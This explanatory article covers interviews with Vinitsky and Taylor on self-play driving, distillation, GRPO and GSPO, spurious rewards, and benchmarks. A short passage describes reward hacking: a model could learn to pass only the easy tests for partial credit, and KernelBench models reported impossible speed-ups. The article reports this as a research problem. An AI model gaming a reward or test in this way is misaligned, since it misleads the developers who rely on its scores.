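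They tested the cars among replayed recordings of human traffic. The car trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.7% for the car trained with 30 minutes of human driving. Using 30 hours was no better. A model trained mainly by imitation, on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6%. The replayed traffic can't react to the car, and the car trained with 30 minutes of data left the road more often than the one trained with none (1.4% against 0.6%). Even so, training entirely without human data now looks more useful as a demonstration than as a way to build a car. *SPACeR* (2025), which also anchors self-play to a model of human driving, names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

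Perception is the other part of the gap. Self-play cars rely on exact information about their surroundings that, according to *Pictura* (2026), few if any on-board sensors could supply. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), by Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, who again include Vinitsky, begins to address this. The team trained a network on simple rendered images of boxes and lanes, then retrained only its perception part on real camera data. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the network scored 38.5, just ahead of the 38.1 scored by the best comparable system trained on human driving.

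This is still a benchmark. The Apple and Tartu teams did no road tests either, and the Tartu team considers its collision rates too high for real traffic. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving software for lorries, uses self-play agents as the traffic in its simulator, but that isn't evidence of how safely the lorries drive, and Vinitsky's "pretty okay" remains a guess.

### More samples, small networks

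Lambert asked what must be scaled up to make this kind of learning work. Vinitsky answered that it was the total amount of experience. He said that at a trillion samples, training became very stable and every run succeeded. He called making the network larger "a little iffy" because a larger network takes longer to choose each action and so generates fewer samples. He expected the approach to work wherever a simulator is fast and close enough to reality.

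The agents need so many samples because they explore very inefficiently, mostly by trying things at random. Vinitsky said the reinforcement learning that works is largely about "dodging the exploration problem". People choose tasks with clear rewards and then run enough attempts. He expected the people who write those tasks to become the bottleneck eventually. Large numbers of possible actions are also a problem. He said around 500 had proved manageable, but at 5 million "all bets are off".

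Later work mostly supports him on network size. Rowe and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took too much computation to be practical for a large network that works from images. They used it only to train a small network with exact information, then trained the large network to copy the small one. In early trials in Tartu, larger models made little difference.

Performance evidently depends on how much a network learns from each sample as well as on how much experience it gets. Sisask and colleagues trained two networks of almost equal size, a simpler design on 630 years of driving and a transformer on only 57. The transformer still scored higher on Waymax, 96.4 to 93.6, and completed more of its CARLA routes.

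It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car in simulated traffic with letting the same policy also drive up to ten of the other vehicles. Average performance over six tests was about the same, although the self-play versions had twice as many training updates in a quarter as many worlds. Once the surrounding traffic is varied enough, the car may mostly need a large amount of experience.

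### Why verifiable rewards are not self-play

Lambert wanted a strict definition of self-play because discussions of language models had muddled the term. He traced the confusion to early reports about Q*, a secret OpenAI project. People who had seen the model said it looked as if it was talking to itself. Coverage described this as self-play, which he thought had misled people for a year.

In RLVR, the method that Tülu 3 and R1 share, the model works alone on a fixed set of questions. No other agent changes its behaviour as the model improves, so the questions don't get harder. DeepSeek's algorithm compares several answers from the same model, but the model doesn't write them in response to one another. Vinitsky added that even a very long chain of thought in a sense amounts to a single final action, which determines the outcome. A car in traffic, by contrast, acts repeatedly, and others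 react each time.

R1 supports the distinction, since it improved enormously without an opponent. For the same reason, its success is not evidence that language models can keep making each other better, as Go programs do. Vinitsky found it odd to use self-play to refine what a model already knows. He was more excited about models learning new tasks together, which he was working on himself. Lambert guessed that self-play for language models could be several years from taking off.

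### What he expected next

Most broadly, Vinitsky predicted that reinforcement learning would "eat" almost everything people can simulate quickly and accurately. He expected it to let humanoid robots perform any requested movement, but thought deciding which movement to request would remain hard. He was less confident about science, where one simulation of a fusion reactor can take months. He thought self-driving cars were coming but would spread slowly, partly because companies must check that the cars are safe in each new city.

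He also expected agents that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, to do really well. Checking is slow, so each sample takes a long time, but there is "no sim to real gap" because any proof that passes the check is valid. Of his forecasts, this one has held up best. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude, guided by one of the company's mathematicians, proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). We can't tell from the proof alone how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning.

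## Training a language model to reason: the Ross Taylor interview

Apple's simulator produced driving experience very cheaply. A language model may have to generate thousands of tokens for a single reward, so developers must choose more carefully when and how to use reinforcement learning. Ross Taylor had worked on this since before OpenAI released o1. He co-founded Papers with Code, a website that tracked machine-learning papers and benchmark results, and joined Meta through it. He was a lead there on Galactica, a language model for science that came out shortly before ChatGPT, and then worked on reasoning for Llama. By July 2025 he was building a start-up.

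Taylor says in Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI* that o1 was "basically what we were both doing two years ago". Like others, OpenAI had rewarded checkable answers, but it had a very good base model and ran enough ablations to find a recipe that worked. He concludes that the speed of experiments matters more than who has the idea.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning

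After DeepSeek R1, open developers could make a small reasoning model by distilling a larger one or by running reinforcement learning on the small model. Taylor thought people had underestimated how much more efficient distillation is at small sizes. He recalled a paper on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, in which reinforcement learning needed 17 times as much computing as distillation.

The real figure is about ten. For the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from larger models' answers, and continued its training in two ways, using only maths and code:

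| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With further distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 1,800 |

The figures in brackets are the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Taylor may have been thinking of the 17,920 hours. His point still holds after the correction, because distillation also gave better scores.

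In this form of distillation, the small model writes an answer and the large model computes the probabilities it would have given at each token. Training then moves the small model's probabilities towards the large model's. The small model gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one score for the whole answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less to learn from than an hour of pretraining.

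Alibaba's team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve, because only distillation raised the scores in brackets. But each AIME paper has 30 questions, so the improvement is one question per paper.

The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, which itself needed reinforcement learning. That step raised the largest Qwen3 model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. Distillation therefore suits a group that can download a strong teacher, but it can't replace reinforcement learning for everyone. Alibaba used distillation again for the small models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and researchers are still trying to make the method more efficient, for instance in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026).

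### From GRPO to GSPO

GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, replaces PPO's second network with a comparison between several answers to the same problem. The advantage of answer *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

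For efficiency, developers usually have the model generate a large batch of answers, then update the model several times on parts of that batch. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by its new probability divided by its old one, and it clips this weight as PPO does.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object that such a correction works only as an average over many samples, and GRPO has just one sample of each token. The weights therefore add noise, which builds up over long answers and can ruin a run beyond recovery. Their algorithm, GSPO, uses one weight for the whole answer:

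s = (new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)^(1 / number of tokens)

Suppose the four tokens of a correct answer have ratios of 0.5, 2, 1 and 1. GRPO gives the first token half weight and drops the second, because its ratio is above the clipping limit. In GSPO, s is the fourth root of 0.5 × 2 × 1 × 1, which is 1, so all four tokens count fully. If s falls outside the limits, GSPO can drop the whole answer.

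The noise is worst in mixture-of-experts models. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text changed after a single update, which made the token weights fluctuate. Zheng and colleagues had previously made the updated model reuse the experts chosen before the update, which took extra memory, but GSPO removed the need for this.

Taylor judges a paper by the size of the gain, the complexity it adds and whether he trusts the result. GSPO passed because it was simple, followed from basic statistics and seemed much more sample-efficient. Lambert was "still fairly skeptical" because he thought such changes often just fix whatever is blocking one laboratory's model or software. He also doubted that applying the importance weight per answer would be a major advance, since GRPO already gave one reward per answer.

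Later evidence supports each of them in part. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) found that GSPO reached a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. CISPO, which caps the token weights but still learns from every token, did slightly better. But GSPO's gain may not come from the weights that Taylor found convincing. In a preliminary test reported in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), one Qwen3 model learned about as fast when the researchers removed the weights and kept only the clipping of whole answers.

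By November 2025, Alibaba had switched to another algorithm, SAPO, for Qwen3-VL. Researchers still use GSPO to train agents, as in *ACLArena* (2026). However, *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating a whole chain of reasoning as one unit.

### Why random rewards raised Qwen's scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues, including Lambert, cast doubt on many published gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with GRPO, but replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

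| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

A model should learn nothing from a random reward, since good and bad answers are equally likely to get a positive advantage. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in one round. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many rounds this favours whatever the model already tends to do.

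Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, but only 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% instead of 28.0%, but that doesn't fit the overall score.) After the training, up to 95.6% of answers contained code. Just making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. When the team removed clipping, scores rose or fell by chance from run to run.

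Code can't be the whole explanation. If every answer had contained code and succeeded at the old rate, the score would have been about 61%, not 71%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test. When they gave the model the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen never did this on a newer test. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

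They also found that Qwen's base models score much better without the official chat format, so part of the apparent gain just makes up for a poor starting prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat a well-prompted version of the original model.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues disagree with both explanations. Their analysis suggests that clipping makes a model more certain of its answers but can't by itself improve them. They also report that random rewards improved Llama models, which data memorised by Qwen can't explain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), however, traces the effect to particular layers of the network that switch it from reasoning to recall. Shao and colleagues still gave clipping as the cause when they revised their paper in February 2026.

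The cause is unsettled, but the experiment shows that a gain on one Qwen model is poor evidence for a new method. The 2026 ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a random reward as a control. Lambert also saw the episode as a reason to do such research on fully open models. The experiment doesn't show that correct rewards are useless, since they did clearly better than the alternatives on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models.

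### Too little computing to see what matters

Taylor thought academic research on reasoning had made little progress since R1. A group with little computing power can't tell whether its method will still help in a large training run. The results he valued were "quite boring", such as DAPO's advice not to penalise a model too heavily when its answer exceeds the length limit.

In October, Lambert reviewed a study that addressed this problem directly. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* calls it "a bombshell paper". Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning maths, and found that results followed an S-shaped curve:

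R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after training with an amount of computing C, R₀ is the starting value of R, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In their largest run, the team fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the results from the next 50,000.

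Their results support Taylor's worry, since some methods that did better in small runs had lower performance ceilings. Several popular refinements, including the choice of training problems and the way GRPO scales its advantages, mainly changed how fast the model learned. The ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the network's last layer was computed with 32-bit numbers, which brought the probabilities computed by the answer-generating software and the training software closer together.

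The method still takes a lot of computing. The team ignored roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when fitting curves, and used up to 16,000 on a single comparison. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most groups never get near the plateau. A simpler rule, in which each doubling of computing adds the same amount, fits their runs equally well. Both rules predicted maths results reliably up to twice the computing used for the fit, but predicted coding and planning results less reliably. A small group can therefore forecast how much it would gain in maths by doubling its computing, but it can't tell much about where a method will plateau.

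### Rewarding and testing open-ended work

Taylor said people had greatly overstated the idea that reasoning models don't generalise beyond maths and code. In his view, a model trained on those subjects learns habits that help elsewhere, such as checking its work and not answering too early. The Qwen3 comparison gives this view some support. Reinforcement learning on maths and code alone raised the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 55.6 to 61.3.

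For tasks with no single right answer, developers had begun to use rubrics. A rubric is a list of checks for one request, which a language model applies to the answer. Taylor's example was a review of reinforcement learning for reasoning. The checks might be whether the review compares different methods, explains policy gradients, discusses PPO versus REINFORCE (an older, simpler algorithm) and includes GSPO. An answer that passes three of four equally weighted checks would earn 0.75, so the model being trained can learn from partial success.

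Taylor repeated a rumour that OpenAI needed only 1,000 to 2,000 well-made rubrics to train Deep Research, its system for writing reports from web searches. But writing rubrics takes expertise, and the grader may need to search too. GSPO, for example, was only days old, so no model could have learned in training that a good review should mention it.

Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. Lambert suggested that a model rewarded for the share of software tests it passes might learn to pass only the easy ones. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Taylor's example was KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write faster programs for graphics processors. Researchers had published speed-ups that were impossible on the hardware. Taylor blamed the researchers, not the benchmark, because they hadn't looked at their results.

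Taylor saw an "evals crisis", a shortage of good tests for tasks such as research and real office work. Familiar tests are often too small. On a 30-question AIME exam, a model that can solve half of such questions will typically score about nine percentage points too high or too low by luck. Tests of agents are expensive because each attempt may need its own server and graphics processor. But a small group that builds a good test can influence the whole field. When Ai2 released IFBench, a test of instruction-following, someone at OpenAI told Lambert that the company had already added it to its internal tests.

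Taylor thought SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, was probably the central test of the time. He thought it already had little use left, and too many of its problems came from one project, Django. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

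### The forecasts so far

Taylor asked Lambert what the most important benchmark would be in a year. "It's fully gonna be some agentic thing," Lambert replied. He was right, though the prediction was fairly safe because SWE-bench Verified already tested agents. One of its successors, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), grades a model's code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%.

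Taylor thought AI could solve Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, but that this would "probably take quite a while". Less than sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and a 76,000-line version followed five days later. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both with computer checks.

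The proof also makes one of Lambert's doubts out of date. After reading the rambling reasoning of Qwen and DeepSeek models, he had said that such models were not a route to discovery in their current form. But the proof has little bearing on Taylor's main argument, which was about the natural sciences, because a mathematical proof doesn't require instruments or experiments. Taylor said that progress in the natural sciences depends on instruments and slow physical experiments as well as on thinking, and gave the example of Kepler needing a telescope.

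Both men doubted that a takeoff, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, was near. Taylor called it "very unrealistic" to expect one in the next few years, and Lambert thought there was too little computing power for it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's base models, a measure of their error in predicting the company's own code, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

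This counts against Lambert's July 2025 remark that scaling up models was "no longer the direction". It is weaker evidence of a takeoff, because the figures come from one company and one kind of text, and loss could also fall faster because of more computing or better data, not only because of research done by AI. Taylor's "next few years" are also not over, as only sixteen months have passed.
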